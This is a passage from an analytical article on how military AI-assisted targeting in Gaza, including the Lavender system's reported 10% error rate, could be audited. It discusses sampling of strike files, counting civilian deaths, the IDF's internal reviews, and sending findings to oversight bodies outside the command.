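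An auditor's clearance would not help if the records were wrong. If, as TRT Haber relays, the military recorded every marked person it killed as a "terrorist", an auditor who relied on that label would find no errors. If the records concealed only half the errors, the audit of 200 files would show an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. The people rechecking files should work from the original intercepts and phone data, without knowing what happened to the man, and look for outside evidence such as employment records.

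Counting the dead is even harder. Tripp says that assessments after a strike generally focus on whether it hit the military target, and that "no state in the world really knows how" to count civilian casualties systematically. Hathaway and colleagues describe the same weakness in the US military, which relies largely on video recorded for purposes other than assessing civilian harm. They recommend adding satellite images, household surveys and reporting from the ground. The Intercept found that American investigators rarely interviewed survivors.

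### The Israeli military's own reviews

The IDF said in January 2025 that its investigative mechanisms had been active throughout the war and were examining many hundreds of incidents and allegations. It said the mechanisms led to improvements and, where necessary, to measures against those responsible, and that it regularly reviewed its intelligence procedures and updated them as needed. In October 2026, the IDF said it reviewed hundreds of incidents to draw operational lessons, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. It acknowledged mistakes and said suspected violations could lead to disciplinary measures or criminal investigations.

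TRT Haber, citing Ben Daniel's article, gives a much lower figure of about 150 files examined by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes, with no senior officer brought to trial. The two sides may be counting different things, since a review for operational lessons need not involve opening a legal file.

The number of cases matters less than how the military chose them. A random sample of 150 strikes could estimate a 10% error rate to within about five percentage points. But inquiries that begin with a complaint or a known accident cannot show how often ordinary strikes go wrong. The military did not explain in either statement how it selected the incidents, or whether anyone compared them to find a common cause. Its reviews of intelligence procedures could amount to an audit of the pattern of strikes, but outsiders cannot tell unless it publishes the method and results.

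### Judging by results

The IDF objects to having its conduct judged by results, and this objection is legally sound. It also argues that the same rules produce different outcomes in different wars, and research on other wars gives this some support. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) found that civilian harm in Iraq and Syria rose with the intensity of explosive weapon use in cities, and that the American-led and Russian campaigns had similar outcomes despite their different tactics. A high death toll is therefore weak evidence of which rules an army followed.

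The recheck of 200 identifications would use only evidence available before the strikes, so the objection does not apply to it. Comparing estimated deaths with actual deaths does depend on the results of strikes, but its purpose is to correct later estimates. Once commanders know that an estimate of 12 deaths usually means 20, they should expect 20, and the legality of their later decisions will be judged on that basis.

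### Who would act on the finding

The command that wrote a rule may be reluctant to find fault with it. In March 2017 an American airstrike in Mosul's al-Jadida district killed at least 140 civilians, according to the UN human rights office. The Washington Times (2017) reported that a Pentagon investigation found the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. Following the rules may clear a pilot, but it does not show that the rules protected civilians well enough.

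The reported check of Lavender was a small pattern audit. It found a 10% error rate, and the army responded by relaxing the human checks. Better statistics would not have prevented that decision, because the people who made it already knew the error rate.

Auditors could also send their findings to someone outside the command, such as an attorney general or a parliamentary committee with security clearance. This would not guarantee a change, because political leaders may want more strikes too. Hathaway and colleagues warn that the Pentagon's current leadership seems ready to reverse recent reforms meant to reduce civilian harm. But even an auditor with no power to stop a strike could record a dated warning. Commanders who then kept the same identification standard could no longer claim not to know how often it failed.
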